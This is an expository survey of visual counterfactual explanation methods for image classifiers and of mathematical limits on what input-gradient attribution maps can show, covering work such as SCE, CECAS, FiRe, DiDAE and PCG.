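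In a photograph, minimising the sum of squared changes favours changes too small to see. Suppose each of 10,000 pixel values has a derivative of 0.01 and the logit has to rise by 1. By the linear approximation, we could change 100 of them from black (0) to white (1), or raise all 10,000 by 0.01, which would be invisible. The sum of squares is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the formula gives the invisible change. The sum of absolute changes is 100 in both cases, so minimising that would not favour either change.

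Wachter and colleagues add that x′ should describe a possible world. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance test and race, coded as 0 or 1. When they used squared distance to find counterfactuals, some had race values of 0.3, 0.9 or −0.3. The equivalent for images is a pixel array that lies off the data manifold.

They also point out that, with distances like these, a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision about that person depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the decision was independent of race, because a different change may have given a smaller distance. Similarly, a background that stays the same in a counterfactual image may still affect the classifier's decision.

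### Sparse changes without a generator

*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) still works on pixels, but looks for changes confined to a few places. Its search adapts the Frank-Wolfe method, which at each step finds the permitted change that would most raise the linear approximation of the score, then moves part of the way towards it. If the limit is on the sum of absolute changes, the whole allowance goes to the pixel value with the largest derivative, which is pixel 2 in the four-pixel classifier. After a few steps, only a few values have changed.

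Boreiko and colleagues report that earlier methods altered backgrounds unnecessarily, while theirs makes subtle changes specific to the target class. They also used it to find ImageNet classifiers that relied on spurious features. The method needs a robust classifier, because a standard one would still give adversarial examples. But it uses no generator, so nothing in the picture comes from what a second model has learned about how photographs look.

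### Gradient steps in latent space

As with class images made through a generator g, a program can change the generator's input z, a short list of numbers called a latent code, instead of the pixels. An encoder first finds a code whose image resembles the photograph. The program then changes that code in small gradient steps to lower the loss for the target class.

Backpropagation through the generator filters the input gradient. The derivative with respect to each latent variable is the dot product of the input gradient and the change in the image per small change in that variable. Any part of the gradient that is orthogonal to all of these image changes contributes nothing to the derivatives.

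Using an image generator removes much of the noise but not every adversarial example. A powerful generator can still produce faint textures that change the classifier's answer, and the resulting images may lie on the data manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* compares four methods of this kind. REVISE penalises pixel distance from the original image, while VSGD uses only the classification loss. RSGD adjusts each step according to how much it changes the pixels, and RSGD-C according to how much it changes the classifier's features.

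### Diffusion models steered by a classifier

To make a counterfactual image with a diffusion model, a program adds noise to a photograph and then uses the model to remove it in small steps. At each step, the gradient of the target class's log probability pushes the image towards that class. More noise at the start allows larger changes but loses more of the original.

The classifier has usually learned from clean images, so it needs a clean version of the noisy image at every step. DiME gets one by running the whole denoising process each time, which is slow. FastDiME is faster because it estimates the clean image in one step, but the result is less accurate. ACE starts from an adversarial attack and passes the attack's gradients through the diffusion model to filter out noise.

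*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) belongs to the same family. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) groups it with methods that encode the photograph once and then use the classifier to steer the noisy version.

When the classifier is a standard one, the gradient of a robust classifier can serve as a further filter. One way is to choose the direction closest to the robust gradient among those within a fixed angle, say 30 degrees, of the standard gradient. If the two gradients are perpendicular, a step of length 1 combines 0.87 of the standard direction with 0.5 of the robust one. In the linear approximation, this raises the standard classifier's score 87% as much as a step of the same length along its own gradient. But part of the visible change then comes from the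 robust classifier, which isn't making the decision.

Gradients from robust classifiers improve generated images. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, trained a robust classifier on noisy images and used it to steer a diffusion model. They measured FID, which compares the features of generated and real images in a standard network. Lower values mean closer matches. On ImageNet, FID was 5.91 without a classifier, 2.97 with a standard one and 2.85 with the robust one. The difference between the two classifiers is small, but people comparing pairs of images showed a clearer preference for the robust version. However, Kawar and colleagues aimed to improve image quality, which doesn't necessarily make an image a more faithful explanation of the classifier.

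### Validity, closeness, sparsity and realism

Researchers usually score counterfactual images on four properties, each of which has a blind spot.

| Property | Common measure | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Flip rate: how often the classifier's answer changes | Adversarial examples count as successes |
| Closeness | LPIPS: distance between two images in a network's features | Adversarial changes can mislead that network too |
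| Sparsity | Number of labelled attributes that change, such as glasses or a beard | Changes that nobody labelled don't count |
| Realism | FID between counterfactual and real images | Counterfactuals keep most of a real photograph, which lowers FID |

To correct the last problem, some researchers split the set of photographs into two halves and compare the counterfactuals from one half with the originals from the other. But a method could score well on all four measures and still fail to show what the classifier uses, because a good generator can make the images realistic and a strict limit on changes can keep them close to the originals.

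Bender and colleagues add a validity test. They train a new network to imitate the classifier and check whether the counterfactual also changes the new network's output. Noise that changes only the original classifier's output fails this test.

### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Browne and Swift argued in 2020 that no distance measure can separate explanations from adversarial examples, and that the two differ in whether the changed features mean anything to people. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, from January 2026, disputes this. Its method, PCG, explains standard classifiers but measures distance in the features of a robust network. Adversarial noise has little effect on these features, so it counts as a small change, while a visible change to fur or ears counts as a large one.

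The distance uses activations from five depths of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, from the first layers to the last. PCG represents a path as a series of latent codes z₀ to z_T, usually with T = 10, and gives it the energy

E = (T/2) Σᵢ Σₖ (1/Nₖ) ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²

Here hₖ is the robust network's activations at depth k, and normalising by their number, Nₖ, keeps large layers from dominating. Squaring the differences favours even steps without detours. If a feature has to change by 10 in two steps, steps of 5 and 5 give a sum of squares of 50, steps of 9 and 1 give 82, and overshooting with steps of 12 and −2 gives 148.

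In the first phase, the program encodes the original image, perhaps of a cat, and any photograph of the target class, perhaps a dog. It keeps these two encodings fixed and lowers the energy of the path between them for 200 steps. These updates do not use the classifier being explained.

In the second phase, which lasts 300 steps, the dog end can move too. The program now minimises

E + λℓ(f(g(z_T)), y′)

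where ℓ is the classification loss for the target class. Low energy pulls the end towards the cat, and the loss keeps it in the dog class. The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. When the researchers kept λ at 0.0001 throughout, only 37% of the paths still ended in the target class, compared with 95% when it grew.

Re-anchoring shortens the path further. Every 50 steps, the program takes the images on the path that the classifier already assigns to the target class and makes the one closest to the original the new end. It then adds images in between to restore the original number. If the path first ran from a cat to an unrelated dog, it therefore ends at a dog much like that cat.

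The researchers tested PCG on animal faces, human faces and plant leaves, with StyleGAN generators and mostly VGG-19 classifiers. The table gives the results for animal faces. The margin is how much closer the final images are to training images of the target class than to other training images, measured in the features of a second robust network.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | FID with robust features | LPIPS | Margin |
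|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | −0.48 |
| VSGD | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

REVISE has the highest flip rate and a negative margin, which suggests that many of its images are adversarial examples. PCG's advantage is large, but its exact size is uncertain because another comparison in the paper, apparently with the same settings, gives 7.1 for robust FID and 0.42 for the margin. PCG took 3.4 minutes per image, compared with 1.6 for VSGD and 5.7 for RSGD. The choice of dog photograph mattered little. Results from 15 different starting dogs differed from each other about a fifth as much as two random dogs do.

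PCG does best on the robust measures, which is partly expected because it minimises distance in robust features. The scoring network was separate from the one PCG uses, but both were adversarially trained. More importantly, the explained classifier's loss applies only to the last image. The generator and the robust network mostly determine the images in between, so the order in which ears or fur change isn't evidence about the classifier. If the classifier relies on patterns that people can't see, PCG will tend not to show them, because its distance measure discourages such changes.

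### What the generator contributes

For example, suppose a generator for the four-pixel classifier has a single latent number, which brightens or darkens pixels 1 and 2 equally. Because the generator can't darken pixel 2 alone, it can get from grey to the boundary with A only by turning both pixels black. The resulting picture makes a dark pixel 1 look like evidence for A, although darkening pixel 1 counts against A.

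When distance is measured in pixels, an unnecessary change adds to the distance, so the nearest counterfactual leaves it out. A generator can make an unnecessary change along with a necessary one, which undermines the stronger half of Wachter and colleagues' asymmetry. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a classifier for blond hair. An older generator-based method changed hair colour, sex and makeup together. These attributes also go together in the training photographs, so the pictures couldn't show which of the three mattered to the classifier.

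A generator can also keep a cue the classifier uses from appearing in the images. If the generator's training images contained no watermarks, it probably can't add one, even if a watermark would greatly raise the classifier's score.

A few checks can separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's. Decoding the unedited latent code shows which differences from the photograph come from the generator alone. Running the procedure with a second classifier shows which changes appear regardless of the classifier. Copying a single changed region into the original photograph also helps, as it does for paths in pixel space.

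### Exposing the background or protecting it

Two methods from 2025 treat spurious cues in opposite ways. Bender and colleagues argue that if a classifier relies on the background, its counterfactual image must show this, and that showing it matters more than how good the image looks.

The SCE method first trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients through a diffusion model. After each step, it restores the original pixels outside the main area of change, and it stops when the original classifier's prediction changes. For a second counterfactual, it locks the changes made in the first, so the search has to find a different change. A second counterfactual is useful when a classifier uses several cues, because a single image may show only one.

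Bender and colleagues tested SCE on face photographs with a copyright tag in one corner that usually went with smiling. SCE changed the classifier's answer for 94% of the images, and all of these changes also worked on a new imitation of the classifier. DiME changed the answer for 88.5%, but only 12.4% of those changes worked on the imitation. This test may favour SCE, which searches with a similar imitation, so the results of retraining the classifier carry more weight. A simulated user who knew about the tag picked out the counterfactuals that changed only the tag, and the researchers retrained the classifier with them. Retraining with SCE's counterfactuals removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors on images where the tag no longer went with smiling, compared with 37.8% for ACE and less than 10% for DiME and FastDiME.

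ACE did better than SCE on the same smiling task without the tag, with a flip rate of 99% against 81%. Smoothing could also hide a faint cue that the original classifier uses.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, try to keep spurious factors unchanged. Their method, CECAS, takes the classifier's internal features and trains another network to divide them into causal and spurious factors. It then follows the gradient of

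L(F(x′), y′) + αL_S

where F is the classifier combined with a diffusion model, L is the loss for the target class, and L_S grows when the spurious factors change. Qiao and colleagues argue that changing such factors rarely gives useful advice and often damages the picture. When ACE made faces look older, for example, it put dark patches on some women's chins, which they attribute to the correlation between age and beards in photographs of men. On high-resolution faces, CECAS changed the answer about smiling for 97.85% of images, compared with 77.5% for ACE, and had a lower FID.

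Qiao and colleagues concede that the classifier may rely on the factors they hold fixed. Their results suggest it does, because the flip rate fell as they raised α. They conclude that many of the changes at low α worked through spurious shortcuts.

CECAS is therefore a poor tool for finding spurious cues. If a classifier recognises zebras partly by the grass, CECAS should leave the grass unchanged and alter the horse until the answer flips. A viewer would see a change that flips the answer but would miss the classifier's reliance on grass. A falling flip rate could reveal that the classifier relies on something in the protected group, but not what. CECAS might also class a strong shortcut as causal, because it divides factors partly by how well they predict the label, and the shortcut could then appear in the picture.

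The disagreement arises because Qiao and colleagues want to show what should change in the world for the label to change, while someone looking for spurious cues wants to know what changes the classifier's output, whether or not it should.

### Fixed noise and separate features

In August 2026, Zeng, Guo and colleagues published *FiRe*, a faster diffusion method. FiRe mixes the photograph with noise once, using 60% photograph and 40% noise, and makes all its changes at that noise level. After each change, a second network predicts a clean image in a single step for the classifier to score. FiRe stops once the target's probability reaches 0.85, or after 15 changes.

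FiRe uses a gradient map to choose where to edit the image. It averages the target logit's gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, and takes absolute values. It selects the 5–20% of pixels with the highest values, keeps the largest connected region, and widens it slightly. FiRe lets changes accumulate in this region and any selected earlier, and resets the rest of the noisy image to its starting values.

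FiRe made 1,000 counterfactual images in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME, the strongest recent alternative, and with about an eighth of the computation. The time excludes the 8.5 to 20.4 hours needed to train a generator for each dataset. When changing smiles on small face images, both methods changed the classifier's decision for 100% of images. FiRe had a slightly lower (better) FID, 0.69 compared with 0.71 for MaskDiME, and changed fewer other attributes, an average of 1.71 compared with 2.78.

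Even without the masks, fixing the noise level instead of gradually reducing it improved FID from 31.5 to 19.1 on larger face images, and the changes spread less into the hair and background. The complete method reached an FID of 1.98. FiRe did worse than MaskDiME on a measure of how strongly the classifier's scores move towards the target, partly because it stops early. The masks could also hide unexpected cues. If a smile classifier uses both the mouth and a small tag in the corner, the largest connected region will probably cover the mouth, and the tag may never change.

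In October 2026, Bender and colleagues introduced DiDAE, which doesn't use input gradients. It represents an image by its features in a fixed network such as CLIP, and uses a dictionary of directions in that feature space. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one property, such as hair colour. The dictionary can come from labelled attributes, from the main directions of variation, or from a network trained to represent each image with only a few directions.

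DiDAE moves an image's features along one direction to the highest or lowest value found in a validation set, and a diffusion model turns the new features into a picture. A linear copy of the classifier determines which way to move. Each direction takes one edit and one decoding, instead of hundreds of backward passes. DiDAE made 47.8 counterfactuals per second on simple pictures of squares, about 2,400 times as many as SCE, and was 17 times as fast as SCE on tissue images.

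The researchers again measured how many errors the pictures helped to remove. DiDAE removed more than SCE on blond hair (35.5% against 23.4%) and on tissue images (35.0% against 22.2%), though its results on tissue images varied widely between runs. It removed fewer than SCE on the squares (77.0% against 90.6%).

DiDAE can also rank the directions a classifier uses. It counts a picture only if the original classifier's answer changes and the fixed network shows that the intended feature changed. Bender and colleagues tested this on a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats after planting water jets as a cue. For the water-jet direction, the linear copy predicted 444 changed answers, and 92 passed both checks. For a direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire", it predicted 309 and only 4 passed, so ranking by the linear copy alone would have been badly wrong.

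On ordinary photographs of freight and passenger cars, this procedure found rail tracks, a cue that Bender and colleagues say nobody had reported. The classifier labelled some pictures of empty track as freight cars. The cue had little practical effect, since the classifier mislabelled only 2 of 45 test photographs with tracks. Many of the edits rebuilt the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the rails were responsible. Adding rails to otherwise unchanged photographs would test that directly.

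## What mathematics says an input gradient can show

Nearly all the pictures described so far start from an input gradient. Some limits on what a gradient can show follow from algebra alone, so they hold for every network, however accurate. Other results depend on assumptions about the data that photographs may not meet.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this amount can be any function h of the image. Each logit S then becomes S + h and its gradient becomes ∇S + ∇h, while every probability stays the same for every image.

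Suppose we add ten times the third pixel to both logits of the four-pixel classifier. For the grey image, the logits rise from 0.75 and 1.25 to 5.75 and 6.25, and A's probability stays at 0.38. The gradients change as follows.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's logit, before | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A's logit, after | 2 | −1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B's logit, after | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
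| A minus B, before and after | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A map of A's logit is now brightest at pixel 3, although changing pixel 3 cannot change any probability. Integrated gradients with a black baseline attribute 5 of the total 5.75 to pixel 3. A masking test can seem to confirm the map, because blackening pixel 3 lowers A's logit by 5. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that such tests measure the change in probability or accuracy instead of in the logit.

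The function h could also multiply each pixel by the matching pixel of a drawing and add up the products. Its gradient is then the drawing. If the drawing shows a cat and its values are large enough, the logit map of every photograph will show that cat, whatever the class.

The last row of the table is unaffected, so this argument does not apply to the gradient of a difference between logits. It does not apply to the gradient of the loss either. The loss gradient is the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients minus the logit gradient for the right class, so ∇h cancels.

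This argument shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a logit map reflects the decision, but it doesn't prove that the logit maps of real networks are misleading. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every h, but the starting weights and any penalty on large weights influence which h a network ends up with.

A robust classifier's logit gradient can be shifted in the same way. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* cites Srinivas and Fleuret as a reason to guide image generation with a robust classifier, on the grounds that adversarial training depends on the gradients and so protects them from arbitrary changes. But the attacks in adversarial training use the gradient of the loss, which h does not change.

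### Small ripples in the loss

Srinivas and Fleuret give a separate argument against trusting loss gradients. Adding a wave ε sin(mx) to the loss, where x is a pixel value, ε is tiny and m is large, changes the loss by at most ε but its derivative by up to m × ε.

In the four-pixel classifier, the loss for class A on the grey image is 0.97, with a gradient of about (−0.62, 1.24, 0, 0). A wave in pixel 3 with ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001, but it can give pixel 3 a derivative of up to 10, about eight times the largest derivative without the wave. Each full wave spans less than a fifth of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so the derivative is useless for predicting the effect of any change that such a file could store.

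SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, which mostly removes a ripple's effect on the gradient. With 50 copies, about a tenth of that effect would typically remain. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a term equal to ten times the third pixel, because that term's derivative is the same in every copy.

Experiments are needed to tell whether trained networks contain such ripples. Smilkov and colleagues observed sharp changes in derivatives, which suggests that something similar but less extreme happens. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the loss gradient is close to zero when the classifier is confident, so small irregularities left by training can easily outweigh it.

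### Logits as a density of images

If logit gradients can be almost anything, it is puzzling that they often look structured. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation treats the classifier as if it also contained a model of what images look like. They define the probability density of an image x together with a class i as

p(x, i) = exp(Sᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes, as Bayes' rule requires, gives back the ordinary softmax probability. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of a logit is also the gradient of the log density of that class's images. It gives the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the class.

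In this account, adding h multiplies the density of each image by exp(h) for every class, which changes how common the image is but not which class it probably belongs to. For example, if h is ten times the value of the third pixel, an image with that pixel white becomes about 22,000 times as probable as the same image with it black.

Gradient ascent on a logit then leads to a peak of the density, and adding the right amount of noise at each step would produce random samples from that density. Jitter and other constraints on class images bias those samples towards natural images. If this is right, a class image may show what the network treats as typical, which can include many features that do not help distinguish the classes.

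Srinivas and Fleuret tested the account by changing how well the density matched real images. Score matching, the method they used, needs only the derivatives of the log density. It minimises the average over the training images of

(sum of the second derivatives of S) + ½‖∇S‖²

This favours logits that are nearly flat at each training image and curve downwards around it, like the top of a hill. Computing the second derivatives would be slow, so the program compares each image's logit with that of a slightly noisy copy, which takes one extra forward pass. To make the match worse, they rewarded the opposite curvature, up to a limit. They trained another network with only a penalty on the size of its gradients.

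All four networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Srinivas and Fleuret ran gradient ascent from random images and tested whether an independently trained classifier could recognise the results.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Density alignment increased | 72.20% | 72.75% |
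| Gradient size penalised | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Density alignment reduced | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The drop to 16.40% is hard to attribute to a worse classifier, since that network was more accurate than the one with increased alignment. But the best result came from the gradient penalty, which doesn't train a density. This surprised Srinivas and Fleuret, who didn't explain it. Smoothness may account for much of the improvement, and density alignment may be one way to achieve it.

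The ordinary network's density was also poor, because it assigned higher values to noisy images than to real ones. This fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that high-scoring images vary in nearly every direction. The density account of why ordinary gradients have any structure is still a conjecture.

Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They replaced the pixels that a gradient map ranked as least relevant with the image's average value, then measured the ordinary network's accuracy. Maps from the two smoother networks were better than the ordinary network's own map at identifying pixels that could be replaced with little loss of accuracy. Smoother networks may give less noisy estimates of features that all the networks share. Alternatively, their maps may locate the object better, and deleting background does little harm to any classifier. In either case, a map can do well on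 this test without describing the particular network that makes the decision.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. If someone must use them, they recommend a network trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

### Sensitivity along the data manifold and away from it

Srinivas and colleagues asked in 2023 why the gradients of robust classifiers look so much like objects. Their answer starts with the data manifold, the set of natural images. Some small changes to a natural image produce another natural image, and the rest lead away from the manifold. We can split the input gradient g into a part along the manifold, g_on, and a part perpendicular to it, g_off.

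Now add Gaussian noise u to the image, with a small standard deviation σ for every pixel. By the first-order Taylor approximation,

f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ g · u

Squaring g · u gives a term gᵢ²uᵢ² for each pixel, with an average of gᵢ²σ², and cross terms for pairs of pixels, which average to zero because the noise in different pixels is independent. The average squared change in the output is therefore σ²‖g‖². If we keep only the part of the noise that leads off the manifold, the same calculation gives σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing one by the other, σ cancels:

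(average squared change from off-manifold noise) / (average squared change from all noise) = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

This becomes exact as the noise shrinks to zero. So a gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold if and only if the classifier is much less sensitive to changes that lead off the manifold than to changes along it. With larger noise, the result holds only if the manifold is also nearly flat.

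For example, suppose pixels 1 and 2 always have the same brightness in natural four-pixel images. The gradient of the logit difference is (1, −2, 0, 0). Its part along the manifold is (−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), and its perpendicular part is (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), which accounts for 90% of the squared length. Pixel 1 has a positive entry in the full gradient, so brightening it alone favours A. But in natural images pixel 2 brightens along with it, and the two changes together favour B.

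Other classifiers, with gradients (0, −1, 0, 0) or (−1, 0, 0, 0), would give exactly the same answers on these images. Their maps mark different pixels, but all three gradients have the same component along the manifold. In general, if two classifiers give the same output for every natural image, their gradients can differ only in directions that lead away from natural images.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof of a related result about ranking features by importance. When two features carry the same information, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, most of which were tables rather than images. They suggest averaging over at least 25 models and accepting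 ties, though the average doesn't describe any single model. Neighbouring pixels usually carry nearly the same information, so two gradient maps that disagree after retraining may both be correct.

### Why standard training leaves gradients off the manifold

The equivalence doesn't explain why a classifier would be more sensitive in one direction than another. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves one reason this happens in a simple network with a single trained layer. Each training step changes that layer's weights by adding multiples of the training images. If all the images lie in a flat subspace, no step can change the weights in directions perpendicular to it, so the weights keep their random starting values in those directions.

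With d pixel values, ℓ directions that the data never use, and k of the m hidden units active, the gradient's perpendicular part almost certainly has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variation. If the images did not vary at all in the others and half the units were active, the bound would be about 0.48. A step of length 1 in that direction would change the output by about 0.5. For comparison, an image with pixel values around 1 has a length of about 55. Melamed and colleagues also prove that one short perpendicular change can flip the answer for many images if there are many more unused directions than hidden units.

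In this setting, some of the noise in a gradient map is left over from the random starting weights and doesn't reflect anything the network learned. A deep network trained on photographs could well have both this noise and the faint but real cues that Ilyas and colleagues found. Melamed and colleagues reduced the leftover noise by starting with smaller weights or by penalising large ones.

A network can also have large gradients before it has learned anything. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves this for convolutional networks with random weights. With high probability, the output is at most a constant a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the input. Moving the input that far against the gradient therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, enough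 to make a positive output negative.

Robust training seems to remove the perpendicular part, g_off, first. Srinivas and colleagues illustrate this with a penalty on ‖g‖², which equals ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖². Reducing g_on makes it harder to tell the training images apart, but reducing g_off does not. This argument is informal, and they acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training has this effect.

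A gradient can resemble an image in another way. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study training images so thinly spread that a network can fit each one separately. Near an image x, a ReLU network computes g · x plus a constant, where g is the gradient. If the length of g is limited, g · x is largest when g points in the same direction as x. Walker and colleagues prove that, under a limit of this kind, the classifier with the lowest training loss has gradients at each training image that are multiples of that image, and that this alignment makes the classifier as robust as possible near those images.

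The gradient map of such a classifier would be a copy of the photograph. It would look perfectly aligned with human perception, but it would not show which part of the photograph mattered. Subtracting one logit from another wouldn't help, because every class's gradient is a multiple of the same image. In experiments, networks came closer to this state when they had more capacity and further from it when they were trained with more data augmentation (altered copies of the images). It is uncertain how close large image classifiers come, but a recognisable map is weaker evidence of which features a classifier uses than it appears to be.

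### Signal, background and the best possible classifier

A gradient can lie along the data manifold and still be uninformative, because natural changes to the background also lie along it. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image's pixels into a signal and a distractor. The distractor is the part whose content is statistically independent of the label, such as the scenery if cats and dogs appear in front of the same scenery equally often. The remaining parts of the images make up the signal manifold.

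They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which computes the exact probability of each class given the image. Its gradient is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

If the distractor pixels contribute the same amount d to the gradient of every class's log density, their contribution to the gradient of a class's log probability is d − Σⱼ p(j | x) d = 0. That gradient is then zero on the background and lies on the signal manifold. The same cancellation removes h from the loss gradient. It applies to probabilities but not to single logits, so if the logits are log densities, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's account, the map of one logit still contains d.

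The theorem doesn't exclude spurious cues from the signal. If zebras mostly stand on grass in the training data, the grass isn't independent of the label, so it is part of the signal. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses the grass, and its gradient correctly highlights it. Srinivas and colleagues mention a collection that mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, where the background partly reveals the label and no distractor exists. They expect the same problem in collections with many varied classes, which would include ImageNet.

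Even a background that is independent of the label can have a large gradient. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two features:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η

Here z is the label, either 1 or −1, and η is random noise. x₂ alone carries no information about the label, but x₁ − x₂ recovers it perfectly. The best classifier therefore has the weights 1 and −1, and its gradient marks both features as equally important. Features like x₂ are called suppressors. If each feature has its own noise term, and the two terms have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are in the proportion 1 to −0.8.

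Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs. For example, a classifier might compare an object's brightness with that of the wall behind it. The cancellation in the theorem then fails, because the wall's brightness changes how well the object's brightness fits each class. For the cancellation to hold, the distractor must be independent of the label and also carry no information about how to read the signal.

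The derivative of −1 is correct, since changing x₂ alone would change the output. But changing the lighting alters x₁ and x₂ together, and the output stays the same. A person who saw the wall highlighted in the map would be wrong to conclude that the classifier was sensitive to lighting.

Wilming and colleagues describe a correction for linear models that multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. If η has variance v, this gives (1 + v) − v = 1 for x₁ and v − v = 0 for x₂. The correction needs the data as well as the model because, as Haufe and colleagues argue more generally, the same weights can mean different things depending on how the features vary together.

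### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested their account on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds and increasing amounts of robustness training. To estimate the manifold at each image, they used 128 directions from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them. They added noise along these directions or perpendicular to them and measured how much the output changed.

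With little or no robustness training, the classifiers were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it, which Srinivas and colleagues call weak robustness. Stronger training steadily reduced off-manifold sensitivity, while sensitivity along the manifold hardly changed at first. In the middle regime, which they call Bayes-aligned, the classifiers were still accurate and their gradients looked most like objects. With even stronger training, in the excessive regime, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, accuracy dropped sharply, and the gradients no longer looked like objects.

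The pattern was the same for gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training, which is good evidence that it isn't specific to one method. The pattern is also a reason not to make pictures with the most robust classifier available.

The evidence about how the gradients look is less direct. Srinivas and colleagues used a separate network to measure how similar the gradients were to the direction in which a diffusion model makes an image more probable. For the main CIFAR-10 results, they added up the logit gradients of all ten classes. But the sum of the logits doesn't affect the softmax probabilities, because subtracting the average logit from every logit makes the sum zero and changes no probability. In the four-pixel classifier, the two gradients add up to (3, 0, 0, 1), which is zero at pixel 2, the pixel that matters most to the choice. Srinivas and colleagues found much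 the same pattern with the gradient of one class at a time, though that also includes whatever the logits have in common. The comparison therefore shows that robust gradients resemble natural changes to an image, but not that they show what separates the classes.

A smaller experiment examined the signal directly, using images that each contained a handwritten digit and, above or below it, an identical letter A. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. Because the letter was the same in every class, the experiment couldn't show what happens when the background correlates with the label.

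Later work builds on these ideas. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* cites the equivalence as a reason for measuring its paths with robust networks. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) adds a term to the classifier's training loss that pushes input gradients towards the manifold, as estimated by an image generator's autoencoder. It does this to test whether the resulting classifiers make it easier for an attacker to reconstruct the kind of images they were trained on.

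### What integrated gradients cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can learn from a map how the output would respond to a change in one feature. Their main theorem covers every method that is linear and has the completeness property of integrated gradients. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients have both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

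The problem arises even in an image with one pixel. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is black. By completeness, the pixel's attribution must equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0, however the score varies in between. The table gives three possible classifiers.

| Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Value on the map | Effect of brightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
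| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Lowers the score |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Raises the score |

A value of 1 can occur when the effect is zero or negative, and a value of 0 can occur when it is positive. The example extends to a whole photograph because, by linearity, adding any function of the other pixels leaves this pixel's value unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class of models is rich enough, as it is for ReLU networks of moderate size, then for any value on the map and any behaviour near the image, some model has both. In the worst case, any rule that uses the map to decide between two behaviours, such as "the watermark's pixels have no effect" and "they have an effect", does no better than tossing a coin, because its chance of correctly recognising the first and its chance of correctly recognising the second add up to no more than 1.

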